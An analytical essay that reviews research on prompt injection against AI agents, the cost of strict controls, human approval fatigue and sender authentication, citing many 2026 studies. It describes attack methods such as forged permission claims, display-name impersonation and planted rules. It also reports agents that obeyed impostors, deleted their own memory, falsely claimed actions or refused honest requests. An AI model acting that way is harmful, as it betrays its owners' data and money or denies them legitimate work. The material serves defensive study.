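| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 500 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
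|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | About 70 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 92% | About 140 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | About 690 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | About 6,900 |

If a model is ten times harder to fool, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is a small obstacle when each attempt takes almost no time or money.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one of ten tasks and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but 500 attempts on each task would break only the one. The figures for Opus 4.6 show this effect. About a fifth of the cases survived 200 attempts, which would almost certainly have broken all of them if each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts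 in the contest, or some 320 per scenario if contestants spread them evenly. They broke 13 of the 37 scenarios, while the formula predicts about 30 at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt.

The formula understates the danger once an attacker has found a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. So an attacker might need hundreds of attempts for the first success but only one or two for the next, perhaps against a different company that uses the same model.

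If attackers can get access to the same model, they can also make most of their failed attempts in private, and the company will see only the final version. Blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages helps against people who experiment on the live system, provided they can't easily come back under another name, but it doesn't stop an attack that works the first time.

### When the context is fake

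Better training might push these rates down much further, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that it will still run into a limit. Their example is an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request looks ordinary, and whether the agent should act on it depends on whether the approval is real, which the agent can't tell from the email. An agent that trusts such emails will sometimes pay a fraudster, but ignoring them would mean sometimes refusing a colleague who is owed a refund.

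Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The norms depend on five factors: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the condition for sharing it, such as the patient's consent. The researchers apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. For the invoice agent, these would include who asked for the payment, who gets the money and who authorised it.

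An attacker can lie about any of the five, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. A second type of attack tries to change the agent's judgement of what is right rather than its view of the facts, perhaps by warning that an important client will leave unless somebody replies at once. A third type puts a permitted request and a forbidden one in the same message, so that the agent treats permission for the first as covering both.

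For experiments with simulated email assistants, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection filter, could hardly distinguish the emails, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because the filters saw only the email, while the right answer depended on what the user had asked for. Many real filters have the same restriction.

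Training a model to resist injections made it perform worse in one case. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission, while a version trained to resist injections replied to 88%. The trained version also replied more often than the ordinary one to emails that made no such claim, so the claims were not the main problem. Both models were bad at detecting that the user had not asked them to write to anyone.

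An attacker model then revised its emails after each failure, in three separate runs of up to 15 rounds. The user had asked the target, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only to read, but it sent an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The attacker did best when it made the permission seem to come from the user. The same emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 (63%) and Gemini 3 Pro (93%).

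That result depends heavily on the assistant's instructions, which told it to act on its own judgement and not to ask the user whether it should send. The attacker had read those instructions. A real assistant could have asked the user "Did you agree to this?", and that would probably have stopped most of the attacks.

Appeals to the agent's judgement rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. They had a 79% success rate on the older GPT-5.2, but the attacker model sometimes broke the rules of the experiment and invented an agreement. In the test of mixed requests, a colleague's email asked the agent to do one permitted task and to send an outsider a message the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. A clear sentence from the user prevented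 most of these mistakes, so they are poor evidence for a permanent limit.

### What the impossibility argument covers

The case for a permanent limit rests on a short proof. Take two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head has approved the refund, and in the other an attacker made the approval up. Let p be the probability that the agent pays. Because the agent has the same information both times, p is the same both times, and so

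chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the real claim = p + (1 − p) = 1.

Training can change p but not the sum. At least one of the two errors must have a probability of a half or more.

The proof is correct, and it applies to people as well as language models. A human clerk with only the email to go on would face the same choice. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say, the proof applies only if the two situations are indistinguishable after every available check. If the agent can check with a trusted source whether the approval is real, it can tell the situations apart, and the proof no longer applies.

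A company that records approvals in its own system can therefore avoid the dilemma for refunds, as long as outsiders can't write to the records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each check covers only some of them. This is a serious problem for a general assistant, which may have to judge almost any kind of claim, but much less serious for the invoice agent if the company reduces each request to a few fields and checks them against its own records.

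The proof also counts any refusal of a proper request as an error, even a brief one. If an agent holds a proper payment for an hour while it asks an employee, that counts as an error, but the harm is usually small. The argument is strongest when the system must decide immediately and has nothing to check, as when a caller has lost every means of proving who they are. No model, however well trained, can avoid both errors in those cases.

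### What would settle the question

For requests that nobody can check, a model cannot learn to reject every injected command. For other requests, the question is still open in principle, though all 13 models in Gray Swan's published contest failed. A single attack that works reliably is enough to show that a model doesn't reject every injected command. Showing that it does is much harder, because a proof would have to cover every possible input. The developers' figures all come from tests, which, as Nasr and colleagues point out, can fail to break a defence but can never prove it secure.

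The most convincing test would be a long public contest on real products, with full details of the defence, unlimited attempts and prizes large enough to attract the best attackers. Gray Swan's current bug bounty, sponsored by Reflection AI and other developers, covers real products and offers large prizes, but it lasts only three weeks. The organisers would need to report how many scenarios anyone broke, not just the share of attempts that worked. They would also need to pair each attack with a similar but legitimate request, and give the agent some way to tell the two apart, so that a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. If nobody broke any scenario for a year and the model still carried out the legitimate requests, companies would have good reason to trust it with those tasks. If attackers kept breaking each new model, even at a rate of one attempt in 10,000, companies would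 still need controls that work after the model has been fooled.

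## How much useful work do strict controls cost?

Controls that still work after an attacker has fooled the model rely on fixed rules, which can block legitimate requests as easily as attacks. A company whose invoice agent refuses half of its legitimate work will probably loosen the rules or switch them off. Measurements from 2025 made that risk look serious. Newer measurements show less lost work, but most of the difference depends on assuming that a person is available to approve what the rules block and always decides correctly.

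### A simulated workplace with planted attacks

Many of the figures come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where researchers can attack an agent without harming anyone. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks have four settings: a bank, a travel booking service, the team chat program Slack, and an office with email, a calendar and file storage. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to summarize unread emails and send the summary to a team leader. The tester hides an instruction where outside text would normally appear, such as an email body. The instruction might be to send the user's calendar to an outside server. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the summary arrived and whether the calendar leaked.

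Testing a system with and without attacks gives an attack success rate and two measures of utility, one for each condition. Utility without attacks shows how much useful work is lost to a control in normal use.

AgentDojo remains a common test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it on 13 models from six providers. However, Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo's scoring sometimes gave an agent credit for a lucky guess.

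### The figures from 2025

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared it with an ordinary agent. They also tested the ordinary agent with labels and the same policy checks, but no way to hide untrusted text from the planning model. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right next step depends on what the agent reads.

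| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Chat | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of useful work at up to 30% for both CaMeL and Fides across all four settings. Few companies would accept that for an agent that staff use every day.

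Some of the loss came from the model rather than the rules. In the travel tasks, the checks alone did not lower the completion rate, because many of the tools are allowed to act on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks. Fides did badly there because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables that stood in for hidden text. When Costa and colleagues switched to o1, an early reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

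### When the email decides what happens next

A better model can't recover the rest, because the steps in those tasks depend on what the agent reads. An agent asked for a summary of three emails in the team chat takes the same steps whatever the emails contain, but one told to "do what this email asks" has to get its steps from the email. In many of the banking tasks that Fides failed, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues count these failures as the system working as intended.

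Suppose an office manager tells an agent to do what a builder asks for in an email. The builder wants a site visit put in the calendar, a new phone number added to the contact list and a £240 deposit paid. An ordinary agent reads the email and does all three. It might also follow another instruction that somebody had slipped into the email.

CaMeL can't plan these three actions because it has to finish its plan before any model reads the email. Fides can ask the quarantined model which requests from a short list the email contains, and a policy may accept an answer that limited. The calendar entry could then go ahead. The deposit would have to wait, because a careful company wouldn't let an outsider's email trigger a payment, even if the request were chosen from a list. If the planning model read the email, a policy that treats all three actions as consequential would block them.

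The manager has left a decision to the builder, but the rules exist to stop outsiders from making such decisions, so the system can only ask the manager.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to strict controls, because the ordinary agent gets its high score by acting without asking for approval. Many real products don't allow this. GitHub's programming assistant, for example, can read files freely in one popular editor but needs the user's approval for other actions. Labels may save people work if an ordinary agent must ask before every consequential action and an agent with labels asks only when an action would break a rule.

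The researchers therefore propose measuring autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent can complete without a person's approval while security holds. In their experiments they count approvals. If vᵢ is the number of actions in task i that need approval, then

approval load = the sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks,

completion at k = (tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) ÷ (all tasks).

With k = 0, the second formula gives the share of tasks that the agent completes alone. With no limit on k, it gives the ordinary completion rate. These are the AgentDojo results for GPT-5, the newest model in the study:

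| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Approvals across the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 72% | 35% | 52 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 72% | 43% | 40 |
| Fides | 79% | 57% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 80% | 73% | 7 |

Prudentia, the researchers' own extension of Fides, gives its planning model the rules so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks alone as the ordinary agent did with unlimited help. With GPT-4o, however, it completed 43% of tasks alone, fewer than Fides at 50%.

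Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, where one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The office manager could endorse the builder's email once. But the agent would then treat everything in that email as trusted, so if the manager overlooked a hidden fourth instruction, no later label check would stop it. The scores don't include this risk because the researchers assume that the person would catch any attack.

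Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a code-sharing site, with attacks planted in posts. Across four models, the attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks, partly because it never saw the distracting text. But WASP has only two legitimate tasks, commenting on a post and upvoting one, and the agent can do both without acting on anything written in the post. Strict rules can therefore leave useful work almost unaffected on such tasks, but WASP doesn't test their effect when the agent has to find its next step in the text.

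The extra protection also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, Fides cost an average of 1.5 to 3.3 cents per task, depending on the setting. That was 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as the ordinary agent with label checks. Prudentia cost about 4 to 10 times as much as that agent, but still under 7 cents per task. For many companies the delay will matter more than the money, because each extra request to a model takes time and a person on the phone has to wait for it.

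### Results from late 2026

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied labels to agents that use a web browser. Website owners mark which parts of a page they vouch for and who may read them, and the system hides untrusted or private parts until the agent needs them. The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 tasks and 56 attacks, and tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. No attack succeeded, and the protected agents completed 67% to 86% of the tasks, depending on the model, when every necessary approval was granted.

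For three of the models, this was about 5 to 11 percentage points below the undefended agent. Claude Opus 5 did about equally well with or without the protection, and Claude Opus 5.5 did 9 points better with it. Anthropic's safety filters had stopped the undefended agent when it handled attachments containing passwords or phishing messages, and the protection avoided some of these refusals by hiding the attachments. The protected agents needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task and cost roughly twice as much to run, at $0.37 to $1.42 per task.

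The most recent figures come from tests of Flowsh, which tracks labels through shell commands. Kim and colleagues tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks of their own and on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They ran every task three times with an approver who never makes a mistake and three times with no approver. They compared Flowsh with an unrestricted shell, which, when there was an approver, had to ask before every action it couldn't show to be safe.

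| Test | Unrestricted shell | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, ideal approver | 96% completed, 6.7 approvals each | 88% completed, 1.2 approvals each |
| Office tasks, no approver | 94% completed | 59% completed |
| Terminal-Bench, ideal approver | 78% completed, 9.7 approvals each | 68% completed, 0.4 approvals each |
| Terminal-Bench, no approver | 78% completed | 62% completed |
| Attacks, no approver | 100% succeeded | 0% succeeded |

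So even with a current model, strict rules blocked over a third of the office work when nobody was available to approve exceptions. Nearly all of the blocked work combined untrusted and private data. Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that used untrusted but public data. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted and private data when working alone, and 21 of 27 with the approver. Willison's trifecta includes this combination, so the rules are blocking work that is actually dangerous.

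Some of the loss on Terminal-Bench has little to do with security. About a quarter of Flowsh's failures with the ideal approver happened because the task needed a program to keep running in the background, and Flowsh stops every program when its command ends. A later version might fix that. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh than with the unrestricted shell.

### Whether people read the requests

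Real approvers make mistakes, and the best public evidence about them comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests accumulated. The software vendor Hyrax says the figure was 97% by August 2026.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all requests, and someone who never reads them will approve 100%. People also refuse harmless requests, for instance because they have changed their minds about the task, and these refusals could easily hide such a small difference. Judging the reviewers requires knowing how often they refused the harmful requests.

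Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's controlled study of 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced the text of one permission request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. Some of that decline may have occurred because testers who approved everything without reading reached their fiftieth request sooner.

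Claude Code's automatic safety check, Auto Mode, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. Anthropic, which has an interest in this result, published it while making Auto Mode the default for most users. Willison pointed out that the check would still have let through the other 11%. Nobody had designed those commands to fool Auto Mode, whereas Rehberger's attack on it worked most of the time.

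Human approval would probably work better for the invoice agent than it did in the study. A paid tester has less to lose than an employee guarding the company's money, and a shell command is harder to understand than a request to pay £4,200 to a new account. But the study undermines any security claim that depends on people answering dozens of requests in a row, as they would have to with the ordinary agents in these comparisons.

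It is also a reason to prefer systems that rarely request approval. When Kim and colleagues attacked Flowsh, its first approval request concerned the attack in 39 of 45 runs. An employee who hasn't just clicked through many harmless requests should have a better chance of noticing the attack, though Kim and colleagues haven't tested this with people. Isolating the agent can also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic cut permission requests by 84% by letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox that limited where it could write files and blocked network access by default.

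Another way to interrupt people less often is to have them approve a plan instead of each step, as in Plan Mode in Anthropic's Claude Code. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans and interprets this as a sign that they read plans carefully. The rate may reflect careful reading, or plans may be wrong more often than individual steps. A rejection rate alone can't show which explanation is right, just as an acceptance rate alone can't prove carelessness.

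### Narrow, repetitive work

Defenders of strict controls reply that many companies don't need an agent that can do whatever an email asks. A restaurant's phone line, for example, only has to make, change and cancel bookings. Callers can choose only among those actions, and the restaurant has already decided that any caller may book a table. The phone line needs a further check only before it changes or cancels a booking.

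The experiments mostly support this reply. The meeting agent that Jacob and colleagues restricted to a few checked fields lost nothing measurable, while their agent for fixing bugs lost about a third of its successes. WASP and Flowsh's results with trusted data also support it. But none of these tests involved a phone line, and real callers ask for things that no preset list of options includes, such as a table for 30 or a refund of a deposit after a death in the family. How much strict controls hurt the restaurant depends on how many callers do this and whether a member of staff can take over. A simple completion rate would miss much of this, because a quick transfer to a helpful waiter would count as a failure and a booking that the caller had to repeat four times would count as a success.

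The loss is harder to estimate for an accounts department. In AgentDojo, 44% of the banking tasks depend on what the agent reads, but researchers wrote those tasks, so the proportion in a real office could be much higher or lower.

Companies that already run agents under fixed rules could supply the missing figures. For each kind of work, they would need to report how many real requests the agent completed alone, how many it held for approval, how many customers gave up, and how many of the blocked actions were legitimate. They should also report how often staff added exceptions or turned a rule off, because a rule that employees work around appears to block little useful work but also gives very little protection. The fairest comparison would randomly assign requests to a strict or a looser version of the same agent, with the same low cap on payments in both. Companies could also test whether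 approvals work outside a laboratory by occasionally adding a fake bad request to employees' normal work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many people refuse it.

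## Does a verified sender make a request safe to act on?

To rely on approvals, or to let trusted senders do more than strangers, a company must be able to verify who sent each approval or request. Call signing and signed mandates are meant to verify this. They can stop attackers who pretend to be someone else, but in several experiments from 2026, attackers succeeded under their own names or with a valid login.

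### Four ways to obey the wrong person

| Failure | Example | Does authentication stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| False sender | A thief phones a bank and gives a customer's name | Yes, if the thief can't obtain or forge the proof |
| Real account under someone else's control | Hackers post from the Associated Press's account in 2013 | Not if the system checks only the account; a separate proof for each consequential action can help |
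| Real sender without authority | A customer asks a bank's phone agent for more credit than the bank's rules allow | No; the system has to check what this sender may order |
| Authorised AI that has been misled | Grok's account, which Bankr let spend from the wallet, posts a payment order that a stranger prompted | No; the AI's credentials are valid |

One attack can combine several of these failures. The Instagram attackers posed as the account owners when they asked for a new password. Once they had it, they controlled real accounts, and anything they sent would have passed a check of which account sent it.

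Nobody seems to have published how often each failure affects automated systems, but fraud against people gives a rough comparison. According to Federal Trade Commission figures quoted in *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, out of about $16 billion lost to fraud of all kinds. Perfect authentication might have prevented much of the $3.5 billion. It would have prevented less of the rest, since a seller who never delivers the goods can use their own name.

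### Judging a sender by voice or name

Help desk staff may not be able to tell when a caller's voice is artificial. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 American adults and 16 recordings, each imitating the first 10 to 15 seconds of a scam call. Half of the recordings used two synthetic voices, and the other half used two men reading the same scripts. The listeners correctly identified whether a voice was human or synthetic 37.5% of the time.

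Guessing would give 50%, but the listeners weren't necessarily worse than chance, because they could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong. They called human voices artificial about as often as artificial ones, which is clearer evidence that they struggled to tell the two apart. Those who had taken cybersecurity training made 9.6 mistakes on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. The study was small and used generic voices rather than copies of people the listeners knew, but it gives companies no reason to let staff judge by ear whether a voice is human.

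Even if staff could always tell an AI voice from a human one, it would be of limited use. The human recordings were scam calls too, and an honest customer may have an AI assistant phone for them. Staff need to know whether the caller is authorized to act for the customer, which the sound of the voice can't establish.

In a text chat, an agent sees the sender's name but doesn't hear a voice. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, an email account and its own virtual computer. People other than the owner could also reach it by email or on the chat service Discord.

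One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already refused this person's requests, it noticed that the account's permanent ID number did not match the owner's and refused again. The researcher then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, and it accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

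Proper authentication would have stopped this false sender. Discord supplies a reliable ID number for each user, and ordinary software could have compared the sender's ID with the owner's before running any sensitive command, in any Discord channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, which is easier but leaves the comparison to the model. They warn that many other communication channels offer no stable ID to compare.

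### Callers who had already logged in

The most detailed tests of automated phone lines come from Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*. They built simulated voice agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company, and tried seven language models in the role. GPT-4o played the attacker, with software to speak its words. It called as an impatient customer, a friendly manipulator, a technical expert, a confused elderly person or someone claiming to work for the company. The attacker had five possible aims:

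- Authentication bypass: getting service without proving who is calling
- Privacy leakage: getting the agent to reveal private data
- Privilege escalation: getting more than the caller's permissions allow
- Data poisoning: planting false records or instructions that the agent later relies on
- Resource abuse: wasting the agent's time, mostly with off-topic questions such as homework

For each aim, the attacker made ten calls in each persona and gave up after ten exchanges. Li and colleagues also compared two ways of connecting the agent to the customer database. In one, the model could read the records and compare a caller's details with them. In the other, it could only send queries to software that held the records and returned limited results. The table shows the share of attacks that worked with direct reading, followed by the share with queries only.

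| Model | Authentication bypass | Privacy leakage | Privilege escalation | Data poisoning | Resource abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% → 0% | 16.8% → 0% | 9.5% → 4.4% | 4.8% → 8.4% | 62.6% → 58.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% → 0% | 18.4% → 0% | 10.6% → 8.4% | 8.4% → 10.8% | 67.4% → 61.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% → 0% | 21.2% → 0% | 14.4% → 10.2% | 11.2% → 12.4% | 57.8% → 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% → 0% | 13.6% → 0% | 8.4% → 6.0% | 6.2% → 9.2% | 43.4% → 53.4% |
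| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2% → 0% | 15.2% → 0% | 6.4% → 3.2% | 3.6% → 7.2% | 36.8% → 48.0% |
| Qwen2 Audio | 18.0% → 0% | 27.8% → 0% | 27.8% → 14.8% | 18.8% → 15.2% | 71.8% → 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.4% → 0% | 20.8% → 0% | 24.4% → 12.4% | 17.6% → 13.2% | 54.4% → 44.8% |

Restricting the agents to queries moved the identity check out of the model, which ended authentication bypass and privacy leakage for every model without changing the models themselves. The tests were small, but the result is plausible because a model can't reveal a record it never receives, and a caller can't persuade it to accept a wrong answer if other software checks the answer.

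Privilege escalation, data poisoning and resource abuse continued, and a better identity check would not have prevented them. For every aim except authentication bypass, Li and colleagues' published instructions gave the attacker a valid phone number and security answer and told it to log in first. The bank's agent was therefore dealing with a caller who had passed its check. That caller could have been a dishonest customer or a thief with stolen answers, and the agent could not tell which.

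The exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern. A language model judged from the transcripts whether each attack had succeeded, and it may sometimes have mistaken an agent's promise for an action. Li and colleagues report 250 conversations per model, which would be 50 for each aim, so the apparent rise in data poisoning for five of the models could reflect only one or two judgments per model. Resource abuse has the highest rates but did the least harm, because an attack counted as successful if the agent answered one general knowledge question. The models are also old by late 2026 standards.

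The agents had instructions never to refuse help or send callers elsewhere, which probably made them easier to exploit. The simulated bank's function for raising a credit limit could approve requests automatically during the tests. In a real bank, that function could enforce the customer's limit itself.

The choice of persona changed the results by only a few percentage points. People got past the identity check more often than the automated attacker did, succeeding 13.6% to 22.0% of the time against the seven models.

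### Checks that agents don't make

An identity check doesn't help if the agent doesn't use it. SEA, a benchmark of 320 tasks in Chinese and English built by He and colleagues, tests personal AI agents that can pay, shop and look up passwords for their users. An attacker played by GPT-5.4, which could only send messages, posed as a relative, colleague or other contact and made a series of requests, often starting with a small sum. The benchmark used logs from the simulated apps, rather than a model's opinion, to determine whether the agent had made an unauthorised payment or given away credentials.

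All 11 models failed some of the time. In the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6, 35.0% against Claude Opus 4.6, 52.5% against Gemini 3.1 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model. GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as GPT-6 in Chinese, at 18.1%, but attacks against it succeeded 43.1% of the time in English. He and colleagues did not test GPT-6 in English.

In half of the tasks, the agent could contact people who would truthfully deny the attacker's story. Attacks succeeded much more often in tasks where nobody was available to ask. But even DeepSeek-v4, the model that checked most, verified fewer than a third of the claims it could have, and the average was 14.5%. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to call back just because it has a way to do so. Software outside the model has to block a payment until somebody confirms it.

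Some models avoided losses partly by refusing honest requests too. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of honest requests that came from real contacts and that it could confirm. Adding a safety warning to its instructions cut successful attacks in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%, but raised refusals of honest requests to 55%. Most other models completed more than 86% of the honest requests, usually without checking them.

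Training can make models check claims more often. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B against an attacker that kept changing its tactics, and rewarded the model for verifying claims. The attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The trained model completed 87.5% of the honest requests, 77.5% of them after a check, and refused 5%. That is a better balance than GPT-5.4's, but the remaining failures would still be unacceptable to a bank.

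The agents also falsely claimed to have taken actions, such as calling the police. The warning that made GLM-5 harder to deceive also increased its false claims from 187 to 221. An agent's statement that it has verified a sender is therefore poor evidence, and a payment system should look for a record of the check.

### A real account in the wrong hands

In the hardest SEA tasks, accomplices controlled the contacts the agent might check with, and confirmed the attacker's story. An agent that rightly called the user's family could become more confident that the story was true. The accomplices' added effect on attack success varied between models. In a real case, a thief who had taken over a relative's phone could also confirm a false story.

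Shapira and colleagues saw a related mistake in agents that seemed to pass a test. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. The agents correctly recognised the email as an attempt to manipulate them and refused to follow it. But they confirmed their view by asking the Discord account whether it still belonged to the owner, and an impostor would also have said yes.

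The agents then treated each other's agreement as further support, although both were relying on the same account. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered. Accepting proof chosen by a stranger would have been risky, but rejecting all of it would have left an owner who really had lost both accounts with no way to prove their identity.

A second channel arranged in advance, such as a security key, would have let the owner recover the account. It stops a hijacker only if the system requires it for each consequential action, because a code the real owner entered that morning doesn't help once somebody else controls the account.

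### Known people without authority

Many of the people who got Shapira's agents to misbehave never hid who they were. Two agents ran commands, including ones to list, move and transfer files, for a researcher who was not their owner. Another agent gave a different researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. He had invented an urgent problem but had not claimed to be the owner.

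The agents refused some requests that looked obviously harmful, so they were responding more to how dangerous a request seemed than to whether the sender had the right to make it. One agent refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but gave the same person the full email, number included, when asked for that instead. In another case, a researcher sent two agents similar requests to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. The first agent later warned the second, which said it would stop. The warning was sensible, but a company can't rely on agents warning each other to enforce its permissions.

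These are case studies, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. The researchers also describe attacks that the agents resisted, including instructions hidden in an image and requests to forge an email's sender. The cases show that identifying people correctly is not enough when the software has no record of what each person may tell the agent to do.

Models sometimes respond to pressure according to whose wishes should count. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models act for an auditor and form an estimate from the evidence, then had someone challenge it without offering new evidence. No model gave way significantly when a client's finance chief asked for a lower figure. When models did give way, they mostly did so for the audit partner or a peer, and moved towards a more cautious estimate. Wang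 found that models behaved alike where professional norms were explicit and differed where the norms left room for judgement. An auditor's duty to resist such pressure from a client is very explicit, whereas Shapira's agents had only a general notion of an owner.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents complied with unsafe requests more often when the requests came from a higher-status agent than when they came from a lower-status one. An agent might therefore be more likely to carry out a harmful request from a verified manager than from a verified junior employee, even if neither is authorized to make it.

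### An AI that has been misled

A verified AI with the right permissions can still give an order that nobody with the authority to give it wants. One of Shapira's researchers persuaded an agent to help write rules for its chat server in an online document that the researcher could edit, and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added harmful rules, and the agent followed them. It removed people from the server, tried to get other agents to shut down, and sent another agent the link without being asked. Its messages came from its own account, so checking the account would have found nothing wrong.

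The danger grows if an agent trusts other AIs more than it trusts people. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested carried out a harmful command from another agent, including models that had refused the same command from a person or a document. This is the most direct comparison available, but the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Controlled tests of persuasion show a smaller effect. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 downloadable models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. Only the increase for AI assistants was statistically significant. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the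 rate for unlabelled participants to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' influence.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, found that labels on a message made no significant difference to the receiving agent's error rate. They studied a common setup where one agent drafts an answer and a second agent, with its own evidence, reviews it. Of the questions the second agent could answer correctly alone, it got 11.1% wrong after receiving the draft, and up to 32% with some combinations of model and task. In most of the cases Gong and colleagues examined, the second agent had copied the draft's specific mistake. Calling the draft an "unverified tool output" didn't reduce the error rate, and neither did telling the second agent to prioritize its own evidence.

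Soffer's and Gong's experiments show that a wrong message from an AI can make an agent give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been right, and that a warning label may not prevent this. An agent might be more careful about a payment than about a quiz question, though. An older paper, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), found that most models sent more money to humans than to other agents in trust games, so the evidence doesn't establish that models generally prefer orders from AIs.

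Ignoring other agents can also reduce accuracy. In Gong's tests, removing the draft when it was correct lowered the second agent's accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. But *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that more trust between agents went with more security risk across 1,488 chains of interaction. A designer can keep much of the benefit by letting one agent's message inform another's answer but not authorise an action.

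Credentials are poorly suited to this problem because they usually stay the same while an agent's reliability changes. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) call this a mismatch between trust and authorisation in *SoK*, a survey of more than 200 papers on agent security. For example, an agent may receive a valid key and later read a malicious email. The key still works, and a bank that checks it learns only that the order came from the same agent as before. To find out whether the email had influenced the order, the bank would need a record of what the agent had read, which a signed mandate listing only the customer's limits doesn't contain.
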